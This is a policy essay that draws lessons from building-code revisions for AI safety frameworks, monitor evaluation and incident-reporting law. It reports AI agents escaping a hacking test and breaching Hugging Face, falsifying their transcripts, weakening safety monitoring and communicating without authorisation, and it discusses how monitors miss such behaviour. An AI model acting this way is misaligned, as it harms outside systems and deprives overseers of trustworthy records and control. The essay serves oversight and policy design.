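New safeguards don't remove what a model has already learned. If reviewers find that a training environment rewarded cheating, they also need to check the model trained in it. They may have to go back to an earlier copy, as Anthropic did in February when it discarded three days of training.

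Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run in August while smaller ones continued. Anthropic acted before training began, delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Anthropic said that the delay was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred. The incident triggers in a typical framework would therefore not have required the delay, just as no new earthquake required Los Angeles to act in 2015.

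Anthropic's six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect may be small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. But postponement was not the stated aim. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal, because that would also protect the models it already has.

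It is harder to know how far the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as a normal pause between models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors apparently didn't expect the measures to hurt it much, though a share price can rise for many reasons.

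In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei gave a minimum length but no test for ending it. A framework should state the security and alignment standard that a new run must meet, so that the run cannot start merely because January has arrived.

### Models with published weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. The company can't upgrade those copies, and it doesn't know who has them. England still hasn't found all its unsafe buildings after nine years, and copies of a model are harder to find because anyone who has the weights can make more.

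A revised framework can still require some action on weights that are already public. The company can test the model against the new thresholds, assuming that a capable attacker has removed every safeguard, and publish the result. If the model proves dangerous, the company can warn the people most exposed, such as the maintainers of software the model can break into, and help them fix the flaws before publishing details. It can also take down its download page and ask other sites to do the same, though this only slows the spread of new copies. Any version the company runs on its own servers should meet the same rules as its other models.

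The framework has far more influence over weights the company has not yet published. It could require the company to run a new model only on its own servers for six months before publishing the weights, because users and testers are likely to find abilities in that period that the first tests missed. If the company discovered a serious flaw in month four, it could still fix every copy. The wait would delay outside researchers, but the company could offset this by giving them supervised access in the meantime. The rule would not stop rivals from publishing equally strong models.

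## Checking whether the revision worked

A year without incidents after a revision may mean that the new rule works, or only that nothing has tested it yet. To find out which, someone has to estimate what would have happened under the old rule. Researchers can often do this for building codes, because the same storm, fire or earthquake hits homes built before and after a code changed.

### Wind losses in Florida

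After Hurricane Andrew, Florida adopted one of the strictest building codes in the United States. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance payments to estimate that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%. An earlier draft covered about one in eight Florida homes and 593,663 claims from 2001 to 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*. Homes built after 2000 lost 47% to 72% less than older ones because their owners made fewer and smaller claims.

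The researchers accounted for wind speed and duration in 18 storms, so the result doesn't simply reflect new homes standing in calmer places. Age is harder to rule out, because the newer homes were at most ten years old and a new roof may hold better than a worn one under any code. The comparison probably also misses some of the benefit, because the statewide code took effect only in March 2002. Some of the "new" homes therefore followed the old rules, and some "old" homes near Miami followed the tougher local code of 1994.

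Hurricane Ian tested the code again in 2022, when the first homes built under it were about twenty years old. The Capitolist's *Ian Recovery Roundup* reports that two studies of the damage concluded that newer codes had made a significant difference.

The code's value for money is less certain than its effect on damage. In the draft, the code added $3,254 to the cost of an average new home and saved $10,093 in damage over ten years, or $3.10 for each dollar spent. Over 50 years, it saved $2.37 for each dollar. In the published version, the figure is $6, although the top estimate of the reduction in losses is still 72%. Such ratios depend heavily on which losses the researchers count and over how many years.

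### Homes on the same street

*Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) uses data on whether each home was destroyed, whereas Simmons and colleagues had only totals for each ZIP code. The data cover 55,408 single-family homes inside the boundaries of 112 wildfires in California and four other western states between 2003 and 2020. The fires destroyed 39% of these homes. The data had to include the surviving homes because a list of burned homes can't show whether new ones burn less often.

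After a fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people in 1991, California required fire-resistant roofs in high-risk areas. In 2008 it added requirements for walls, vents, windows and decks.

The researchers compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire, so they faced roughly the same flames and firefighting response. They also allowed for slope and vegetation. A home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of about 40%.

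Baylis and Boomhower also looked at places without wildfire codes, to separate the effect of the code from the effect of the homes' age. Homes built in 2008 or later did 13.7 points better than homes built before 1998 where the state's code was compulsory, but only 0.6 points better where there was no code. The 13.1-point difference is the estimated effect of the code.

This is the best of the building studies, but the second comparison includes only 281 homes built from 2008 onward in places without codes. Given the margin of error, survival rates there could have improved by up to 7 points, so newness alone could explain about half the gain. The timing makes that less likely, because survival rates were flat for homes built before the early 1990s and improved soon after the rules changed. Ageing would have produced a gradual improvement.

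The study may also understate the benefit, because some older homes had acquired fire-resistant roofs by the time a fire came, and because a protected home also protects the one next door. A neighbouring home built before the codes and standing within 10 metres raised a home's chance of burning by about 2 percentage points, while one built under the codes had no measurable effect.

An effective rule can still cost too much. Baylis and Boomhower calculate that meeting the code, which adds about $15,660 to the cost of a new home, is worthwhile where the yearly chance of a damaging wildfire is above roughly 0.4%. Replacing the roof and outer walls of an existing home costs about $62,760 and is worthwhile only where that chance is at least about 1.5%, which only a few areas reach. *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), the final version of the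 study, again found that the codes helped both the homes they covered and the neighbours.

### Construction dates in Kobe

Japan revised its earthquake rules for buildings in 1971 to require more closely spaced steel hoops in concrete columns, and again in 1981 to make designers check how much sideways force a whole building could withstand. The Kobe earthquake of January 1995 tested buildings designed under all three versions of the rules.

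| Buildings and type of damage | Built up to about 1971 | From then to 1981 | After 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings in Nishinomiya, heavy damage | 9.4% of 3,200 | 8.0% of 3,413 | 2.2% of 4,385 |
| Wooden buildings in Nishinomiya, heavy damage | 46% of 39,924 | 24% of 15,996 | 6.7% of 12,072 |
| Concrete schools across the area, severe damage or collapse | 12.7% of 332 | 6.6% of 166 | None of 133 |

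The figures for Nishinomiya, a city near Kobe, come from *Fragility Curves for Buildings in Japan Based on Damage Surveys*, by Yamaguchi and Yamazaki. They grouped city blocks by how hard the ground had shaken, then compared buildings of different ages at each level of shaking. This adjustment is imperfect because they had to infer the shaking partly from damage to buildings.

They warn that ageing may explain most of the gap in damage between old and new buildings, especially wooden ones. The concrete buildings give better evidence that the 1981 rules worked. At the same level of shaking, the two older groups of concrete buildings suffered similar damage, and only those built after 1981 did much better. If ageing alone explained the gap, the oldest group should also have done worse than the middle one.

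The school figures come from *Improvement of Seismic Performance of Reinforced Concrete School Buildings in Japan*, by Okada, Kabeyasawa and colleagues. Schools tend to have similar layouts, so fewer other differences confuse the comparison. The researchers also calculated strength scores for 74 schools, partly from their drawings, and checked them against the damage. Most schools scoring below 0.4 suffered major damage, and many of those above the recommended minimum of 0.6 had minor damage or less.

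Six schools scored above 0.6 but were still badly damaged. Their columns bent without giving way, as designers intend, but the buildings were left leaning so far that repair would have been very difficult. The researchers concluded that designers needed a second minimum, for strength against sideways force. An AI developer can make the same kind of check by comparing a model's safety scores before release with its later behaviour, and examining most closely the models that passed and then misbehaved.

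### What compulsion added

In places without wildfire codes, Firewise USA and similar voluntary programmes gave homeowners advice and incentives to protect their homes, but newer homes there showed no clear improvement. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that about a third of homes would have had the protective features without any rule. The estimate is rough because it comes from inspections of older homes, and more than half of the inspection records lacked the necessary detail. Among the remaining records, the share of homes with a given feature ranged from 29% for enclosed eaves to 54% for windows.

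Voluntary programmes are still widely used, partly because compulsory rules are harder to pass. Baylis and Boomhower note that attempts to adopt statewide wildfire codes had failed in Oregon and Colorado by 2020. *Does Wildfire Open a Policy Window?* studied eight American localities after destructive fires and found that communities adapted most often under certain conditions, including when such fires were new to them.

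AI safety frameworks could work better than these programmes because a frontier developer employs people who study its risks full time, whereas a homeowner may never have thought about burning embers. Also, only a dozen or so companies have frameworks, and critics read every revision. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the one-third figure to AI safety frameworks.

But voluntary protection fell short partly because people don't bear all the harm they risk causing, and this problem is worse with AI. A homeowner who skips a fire-resistant roof bears most of the loss from a fire, and the neighbours bear some. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. A company deciding how much to spend on containment therefore has less reason than a homeowner to count all the harm it could do.

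California also knew what to require. To earn the top rating, a roofing material must survive 90 minutes in high wind with a burning block of wood on top of it. Few AI safeguards have a test that clear. The wildfire evidence therefore supports compulsory rules for measures that can be checked, such as isolating a sandbox from the internet, but it is little help in deciding where to put a capability threshold.

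Developers could produce better evidence themselves. For example, OpenAI has one framework for its legal duties and another that also covers practices beyond what the law requires. If it reported separately how often it met its legal and voluntary commitments, readers could see whether it met the legal ones more often. The comparison would be crude, since the law may cover the easier commitments.

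Some Californian cities could choose whether to adopt the building rules, and 151 of 208 adopted them or said their own were as strict. Others refused the "very high" fire hazard label, apparently because they feared it would lower property values, but adopted the building rules anyway. One state fire official said it didn't matter what the cities called the areas so long as they adopted the regulations. An AI company may likewise be reluctant to announce that a model has crossed a threshold, so an inspector should check which safeguards are running, regardless of how the company classifies the model.

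### A rule that nobody checks

California's roofing rule also covered existing homes. In regulated areas, an owner who replaced more than half the roof in a year had to use fire-resistant material, and owners of old and new homes alike had to keep vegetation back from the walls. According to Baylis and Boomhower, officials enforced these rules mainly when somebody built a new home and made little effort with existing ones. The rule was sound, since better roofs protected new homes, but weak enforcement made it less effective for older ones. Nobody has measured how many homes burned as a result.

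In Florida, insurers can use a rating that measures how strong each local government's building code is and how well officials enforce it. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) compared these ratings with windstorm losses. Better local implementation reduced losses further, but the statewide code had the larger effect.

OpenAI's monitors had a similar gap before July 2026. They did not cover the hacking tests that led to the break-in. After a revision, a developer should therefore first measure coverage, meaning the share of runs requiring a safeguard in which it was switched on.

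Suppose a monitor covers 80% of runs and catches 95% of the dangerous behaviour in them. If dangerous behaviour is spread evenly across runs, the monitor catches 76% of it overall (0.95 × 0.8). If half of it occurs in the uncovered 20%, the monitor catches only 47.5%. A company that reports only the 95% will mislead readers, particularly if staff leave out the runs that are hardest to monitor.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

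Unlike building researchers, AI developers can run a new safeguard on the records of an old failure. OpenAI did this with the July incident and found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face.

That is encouraging, and a monitor that failed this test would be inadequate. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. Developers who know what an incident looked like can adjust a monitor until it catches that incident without making it much better at catching the next one.

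OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, one of its product controls, on some of the July records. The system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is the fairer of the two tests if OpenAI hadn't adjusted the system after the incident.

A replay also leaves out the people who answer the alert, and on 27 June they let the run continue. The records may be unreliable too, since METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

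A developer should also publish the false-alarm rate on ordinary work beside the number of incidents caught. In Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, which included three break-ins, a monitor that caught all three but wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms, or 470 for each real case. Staff who had cleared hundreds of false alarms in a row could easily clear a real one.

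The best remedy for hindsight bias is to withhold some incidents from the people who build the monitor. They could adjust it on half the recorded cases, freeze it, and let someone else test it on the rest. Companies could also share their records with an outside evaluator, who could test OpenAI's monitor on Anthropic's incidents and vice versa. Anthropic found that its new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which is more informative than another success would have been because it identified a weakness that Anthropic could fix.

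### Exercises that staff don't expect

An outside team can test the whole response by staging an escape attempt in a sealed copy of the company's systems, using decoy targets and without telling on-call staff when it will happen. The team would record how long the monitors took to raise an alert, how long staff took to pause the run, and whether the agent could continue afterwards.

OpenAI has its own models attack its isolation controls, and these attacks take few enough resources to run continuously. But a company's models and monitors may share blind spots, so outsiders should design some of the attacks and use another company's models for them. The attacks should include attempts to disable the monitor as well as to hide from it, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

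A few successful exercises are only limited evidence that the revision worked. If staff stop the agent in 18 of 20 attempts, the observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99%. The company will probably learn more from the details of the two failures than from the percentage.

### Counting near misses and exceptions

Between exercises, a developer can track how often its models try to cross a boundary. This has to be measured as a rate, such as attempts per 100,000 runs with tools, because a developer that doubles its use of agents will probably see more attempts even if each agent behaves as before.

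Better monitoring also raises the number of recorded attempts. Suppose monitors catch 40% of attempts before a revision and record 40 per 100,000 runs. Afterwards they catch 90% and record 60. The recorded rate has risen by half, but the true rate has fallen by a third, from 100 (40 ÷ 0.4) to about 67 (60 ÷ 0.9). A company that looked only at the recorded rate would wrongly conclude that the revision had failed.

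One solution is to run the same monitor over old and new records. OpenAI did this within a training run that contributed to its research model, and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. It could apply the same monitor to runs from before and after its August rules. People would still need to read a random sample from both sets of runs, in case the monitor misses wording that newer models have learned to use.

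Developers should also count the exceptions they grant. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership reject recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. The company could publish how often that happens, how many runs went ahead without a required safeguard and how long each exemption lasted. A few exceptions may be sensible, but if they become more common each month, either the rule doesn't fit the work or staff have found a way around it, and the company needs to find out which.

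### How long a quiet period has to be

Serious incidents are rare, so a developer may have none for months whether or not its revision worked. By the rule of three, if there are no incidents in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/*n*. This is because, if each run has the same chance *p* of an incident, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

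None of the 133 newest schools in Kobe collapsed or suffered severe damage, so the upper bound on their rate of such damage is 3/133, or 2.3%. That is well below the 6.6% for the previous generation.

Anthropic's three cases in 141,006 runs are a rate of about one per 47,000. The table shows what a developer could conclude if the same kind of test found no cases after a revision.

| Runs without an incident | 95% upper bound on the rate |
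|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 242,000 | 1 in 81,000 |
| 1.41 million | 1 in 470,000 |

After 10,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 14 times the old one. After 141,006, the upper bound on the true rate falls to the old rate, but this is still not convincing evidence of an improvement. If the rate had not changed, each of the three cases would have been equally likely to fall before or after the revision, so all three would have come before it by luck one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). It takes about 242,000 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

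These figures assume the developer would notice every incident. If it would notice only half, it needs twice as many runs. The runs also have to be comparable and independent. The developer can't learn anything about hacking tests from a million conversations about recipes, and agents that share a message board don't count as separate trials.

A company that ran 20,000 such tests a month would need a year to reach 242,000, and by then it would probably be testing a different model. Near misses can give an answer sooner because they are more common. If they had happened once in every 1,000 runs and the revision halved that rate, a month of testing would produce about 10 instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 1% of the time. The developer would still have to check that fewer near misses meant fewer serious incidents, as the engineers in Kobe checked their strength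 scores against the damage.

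## Changing government rules and guidance

Laws now govern frontier developers alongside their own frameworks, and an incident can expose a gap in either. Governments usually take longer than companies to close these gaps. England's fire guidance is an unusually well-documented example, because a public inquiry spent seven years on the Grenfell Tower fire and the government now publishes regular reports on its progress in carrying out the recommendations.

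### Why the fire guidance failed

The inquiry published its final report in September 2024. It found that the wording of Approved Document B was unclear, that the construction industry treated the document as if it were the law, and that the government reviewed it too rarely.

Treating the guidance as law probably did the most damage. The legal requirement for outside walls is one sentence long and too general to use for choosing a cladding panel. A designer who followed the guidance had something definite to show an inspector, so few people asked whether a wall that met the guidance would also resist fire, as the law required. Any mistake in the guidance therefore ended up in buildings. Reviews were rare, so the mistakes lasted, and Class 0 was still in the guidance 26 years after the Knowsley Heights fire.

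Even the government has misread its own rules. It first told the inquiry that developers of high-risk buildings already had to submit a fire safety strategy with their applications, but has since admitted that this was "not correct".

The inquiry recommended that the government revise the guidance as soon as possible and clearly warn in every section that following the guidance might not satisfy the law. It also recommended that the government reconsider the assumption that a fire will stay inside one flat, and take advice from people who had not served on similar committees.

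### How far the repair has got

The UK government had completed 30 of the 61 recommendations it was tracking by September 2026, according to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026). It expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029, more than twelve years after the fire. Progress has been slowest on construction, with 9 of 28 recommendations complete, compared with 21 of 33 on other subjects such as the fire service and emergency planning. Some of the construction changes need new Acts of Parliament. The single construction regulator that the inquiry recommended will not exist until 2028 or 2029, according to the timetable in the government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026).

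Revising the guidance does not require an Act of Parliament, but it has still been slow. A consultation on Approved Document B closed on 1 July 2026 with more than 500 responses, and the UK government expects the Building Safety Regulator's recommendations by March 2027, fourteen years after the coroner in the Lakanal House case asked for clearer guidance. The government has, however, amended the document several times since 2017, and reading more than 500 technical responses takes time.

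The delay is harder to excuse for the warning that the inquiry wanted in every section, which would take a few lines and needs no testing. The government could have published it separately in 2024, but instead made it part of the review of the whole document, so it has the same milestones as the most difficult technical changes. Officials did much the same in 2013, when they turned the coroner's narrow request into a general review.

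The inquiry also recommended that the government be legally required to keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees, including what it did about each or why it refused. The government accepted this in principle. *Government publishes reports on improving building safety* (UK government, 2026) describes online dashboards that now track recommendations across inquiries, and the government has marked the recommendation complete. But it promised to cover only public inquiries since 2024, and only to consider making the record a legal duty. The judiciary keeps coroners' reports in a separate public record, so a letter like the one after Lakanal House could still go unanswered without appearing as overdue on the government's list. A parliamentary committee is considering how Parliament should oversee this process and should finish early in 2027.

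The government has done better at choosing its advisers. Its new Building Advisory Committee has a fire safety working group that includes academics, and its chair is Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who was an expert witness at the inquiry.

### What binds AI developers now

The California Legislature passed its frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

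New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents. An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned some of its key definitions with California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped the outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included. The final version does let a new state office write detailed rules.

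The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to manage serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code's safety chapter covers risk management and incident reporting in detail.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (safety chapter) |
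|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Largely as in California | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure; serious cyber breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Framework review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
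| Publishing changes | New text and reasons within 30 days | As in California | Full text and log of changes to the regulator; public summary where needed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Do near misses count? | Only through the deception clause | Largely as in California | Not for reporting, but they can require a framework review |

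A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million for a single violation in California. If the company had a one in five chance of being caught hiding an incident, its expected fine in California would be at most $200,000. That is trivial for a frontier developer, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

### How the laws apply to the Hugging Face intrusion

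Under California's law, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the intrusion. Nobody stole model weights, and nobody was killed or injured. The damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.

That leaves the clause on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The clause exempts tests designed to bring out deception, but ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so OpenAI could not easily use that exception. METR found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which could count as deceiving the developer. But the deception must also show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a few small falsifications did not show this, though the government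 could just as reasonably reply that the clause is meant to cover agents able to alter the evidence against them.

A company also breaks California's law if it fails to follow its own framework, so the dispute over whether OpenAI's tests counted as large-scale internal use matters legally. The rule also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because the attorney general will find it harder to prove that a company broke one. A company can also change a promise it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, and the law doesn't require the justification to be sound.

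To keep its law up to date, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which the 2026 incidents tested. The legislature could fix this by adding that term to the list.

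Incident reports in California are also exempt from public records requests. Officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, and from 2027 they must publish a yearly summary without names. Secrecy is sensible when a report describes an unfixed security flaw. But another developer could wait more than a year to learn of a problem its own systems might share, and the summary may be too general to help.

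The European rules fit the intrusion better. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that one of their models was involved. OpenAI's staff connected the intrusion to its models on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July. The duty may not have covered the research model that carried out most of the intrusion, because the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents, was a released model.

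The Code's rule on reviewing frameworks is even more useful. A company must reassess its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Those grounds can include near misses, even ones involving similar models at other companies. The weakness is that a near miss counts only if it suggests that one of the company's own models poses an unacceptable risk, and the company makes that judgement itself. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in late May might have qualified, but only if somebody had considered whether it met that test.

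### What governments did after July

Members of Congress reacted within days. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release that included a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Two days later, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

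The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, also dates from 23 July. Its sponsors had already been working on it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That is why they could introduce a 74-page bill so soon after the incident. In early September the bill was still with the House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

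The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four kinds of incident but drops the requirement for death or injury from two of them, so any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights would count. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If this had been law in 2026, OpenAI would arguably have had to report by 29 May that its agents were reaching the internet, six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it still had control of a model it could switch off. Congress should define the term in the bill.

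The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. OpenAI and Anthropic left most of these details out of their own pauses in the summer of 2026.

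This power would probably not have helped in July, because the intrusion fell far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe. For lesser dangers, the bill relies on licensed outside reviewers, who would assess the largest developers at least every six months and recommend corrections. They would have to judge both whether a company had followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The official who received incident reports would have to review each one, but would have no deadline for deciding whether the rules needed to change.

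On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, the sightings of 26 May and 27 June will matter a great deal, and so will the company's published account of them. OpenAI wrote in August that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response. Other companies may now ask their lawyers to remove sentences like that. Federal law avoids this problem for building failures by keeping NIST's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule could keep an official investigator's report on an AI incident out of such lawsuits, while still letting courts demand the company's own records.

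Australia was planning tougher rules by November, after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal, according to Information Age. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's own testers had relied on an outdated judgement about internet access. Governments that test models therefore also need a procedure for reviewing their own practices.

### Law, guidance or private standards

A government can write a general duty into law and leave the detail to guidance, as England does with its Building Regulations. It can also put the detail in the law itself, or adopt a standard written by a private body, as American states do with model codes.

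Guidance can be the quickest to change because no legislature has to vote on it, but somebody still has to decide to act. The British government published its advice on cladding in January 2020 and extended it to blocks of every height, then took two years to withdraw it. After the Grenfell fire, the ban on combustible materials, a change to the law, took effect in about eighteen months, while the full review of the guidance is still unfinished. A minister under public pressure may find it easier to ban something than to rewrite a long technical document.

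Guidance is also easier to influence quietly, because few people outside the industry read a consultation on it. The Ronan Point amendment was a change to the law, so MPs debated it in public and the minister had to defend its figures.

Detailed law is clear and courts can enforce it, but its numbers go out of date. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations first appeared in an American executive order in October 2023. Developers can now train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. California's yearly review could recommend raising or lowering it, while the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise it. The sponsors may want to spare smaller companies, but officials may need to lower the threshold if training keeps getting more efficient.

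Private standards draw on people who know the subject and cost the government little, but they carry the risks of packed votes and guaranteed seats. If a legislature adopts a particular edition of a standard, the law becomes outdated when the standard changes. If it adopts whatever edition is latest, a private committee can change the law without a legislative vote. The public may also have to pay to read the rules. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that people should have free access to certain European safety standards because they form part of EU law.

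California officials can accept a federal incident reporting rule in place of the state's own only if it is at least as strict, and they must withdraw the acceptance if that changes. This is a reasonable compromise, and a government could treat private AI standards the same way. An official would approve a particular edition of a standard, publish the reasons and check each new edition before accepting it.

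For frontier AI, I would divide the work — no single design suits every part of it.

The law should define an incident and set the reporting deadline, the duty to review a framework and the penalties, because these are the rules a company has most reason to soften. A regulator's guidance should cover technical matters that change quickly, such as how to isolate a test or what a monitor must be able to detect. Private standards suit things that people can measure the same way everywhere, such as whether a sandbox is sealed.

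Each section of the guidance should carry the warning that the Grenfell inquiry wanted and a date by which the regulator must confirm or replace the section. Companies will object that the warning leaves them unsure what they must do to comply. One answer is to presume that a company that followed the guidance obeyed the law, unless its own evidence showed that the guidance was inadequate. Developers usually know more about their models than the regulator does, so they should not be able to rely on guidance they have reason to think is wrong.

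### Federal law, state law or waiting

The case for a single federal law is stronger for AI than for buildings. Florida needs different building rules from Minnesota because it has hurricanes, but an AI model is equally dangerous in both states. A developer dealing with an escaped agent should not have to work out which states require a report within 72 hours and which within 15 days. Only the federal government can readily combine incident reports with secret intelligence or order a nationwide pause. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece from an advocacy group that supports both federal and state laws, urges Congress to act.

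Stopping the states from acting is much harder to justify. California's law was in force before the 2026 incidents, when Congress had passed nothing comparable. The states also did much of the drafting for the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Act's provisions on frontier models closely followed the laws of California and New York and a bill in Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping limits on state law would make it do more harm than good.

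The FRONTIER Act's limits are narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so a suit like California's might survive if it rests on such a law.

The bill's timing is also a problem. The limits on state law have no separate start date, so they would apply as soon as the bill became law. But developers would have a year to publish the frameworks it requires, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. If the limits cover existing state laws, developers could go for months with no duty to report incidents to anyone in the United States. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

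Federal law could also let states set stricter rules. Miami had a tougher building code eight years before the rest of Florida did, and the damage from later storms showed that stricter codes worked. States that barred local officials from requiring sprinklers in new houses lost the chance to compare places with and without the rule. The drawback is that one strict state could in practice set the rules for the whole country, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for California. A fair compromise would be a single federal form and deadline for incident reports, with states free to require stronger safeguards.

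There are good reasons to leave technical safeguards out of legislation for now. The harm in 2026 was limited, companies are still learning which safeguards work, and a law written around ExploitGym could be out of date before it took effect. These reasons don't apply to incident reporting, because reports would supply the evidence that people who would rather wait want to see. One small office could handle the reports, since OpenAI and Anthropic together disclosed about two dozen incidents by mid-October.

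### A dated decision after each incident

The Lakanal House review failed because nobody had to finish it. A law on AI incidents could prevent that by giving the government deadlines as well as the companies:

1. **Within 72 hours** of having good reason to believe that a model has got into outside systems without permission, the company reports it, whether or not anyone suffered harm.
2. **Within 30 days** of the report, the regulator publishes a short factual notice. It identifies the law or guidance that covered the event, or states that none did.
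3. **Within 90 days** of the report, an official who did not write the rule decides whether to amend it and publishes the reasons. The official may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, to wait for specific evidence.
4. **If nobody decides in time**, the investigators' recommendation takes effect as interim guidance until somebody does.

The default in the last step matters most, because without it the government faces no consequence for missing the deadline. The default could occasionally put a poor recommendation into effect. But interim guidance is not law, so a company could depart from it by showing that another method was at least as safe.

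If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion on 23 July, the notice would have been due on 22 August and the decision on 21 October. The reports from OpenAI and METR came out on 26 August, so the official would have had eight weeks to consider them. In California, the obvious question would have been whether the definition of a critical safety incident should cover an escape that injures nobody. The official might have decided that it should not, perhaps to avoid receiving many trivial reports, and critics could then have pointed out that there would have been few reports.

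After the Lakanal House fire, the decision would have been due on 1 October 2009, or by 30 December if the official had waited for the panel tests. Someone who had not written the guidance would have had to sign it.

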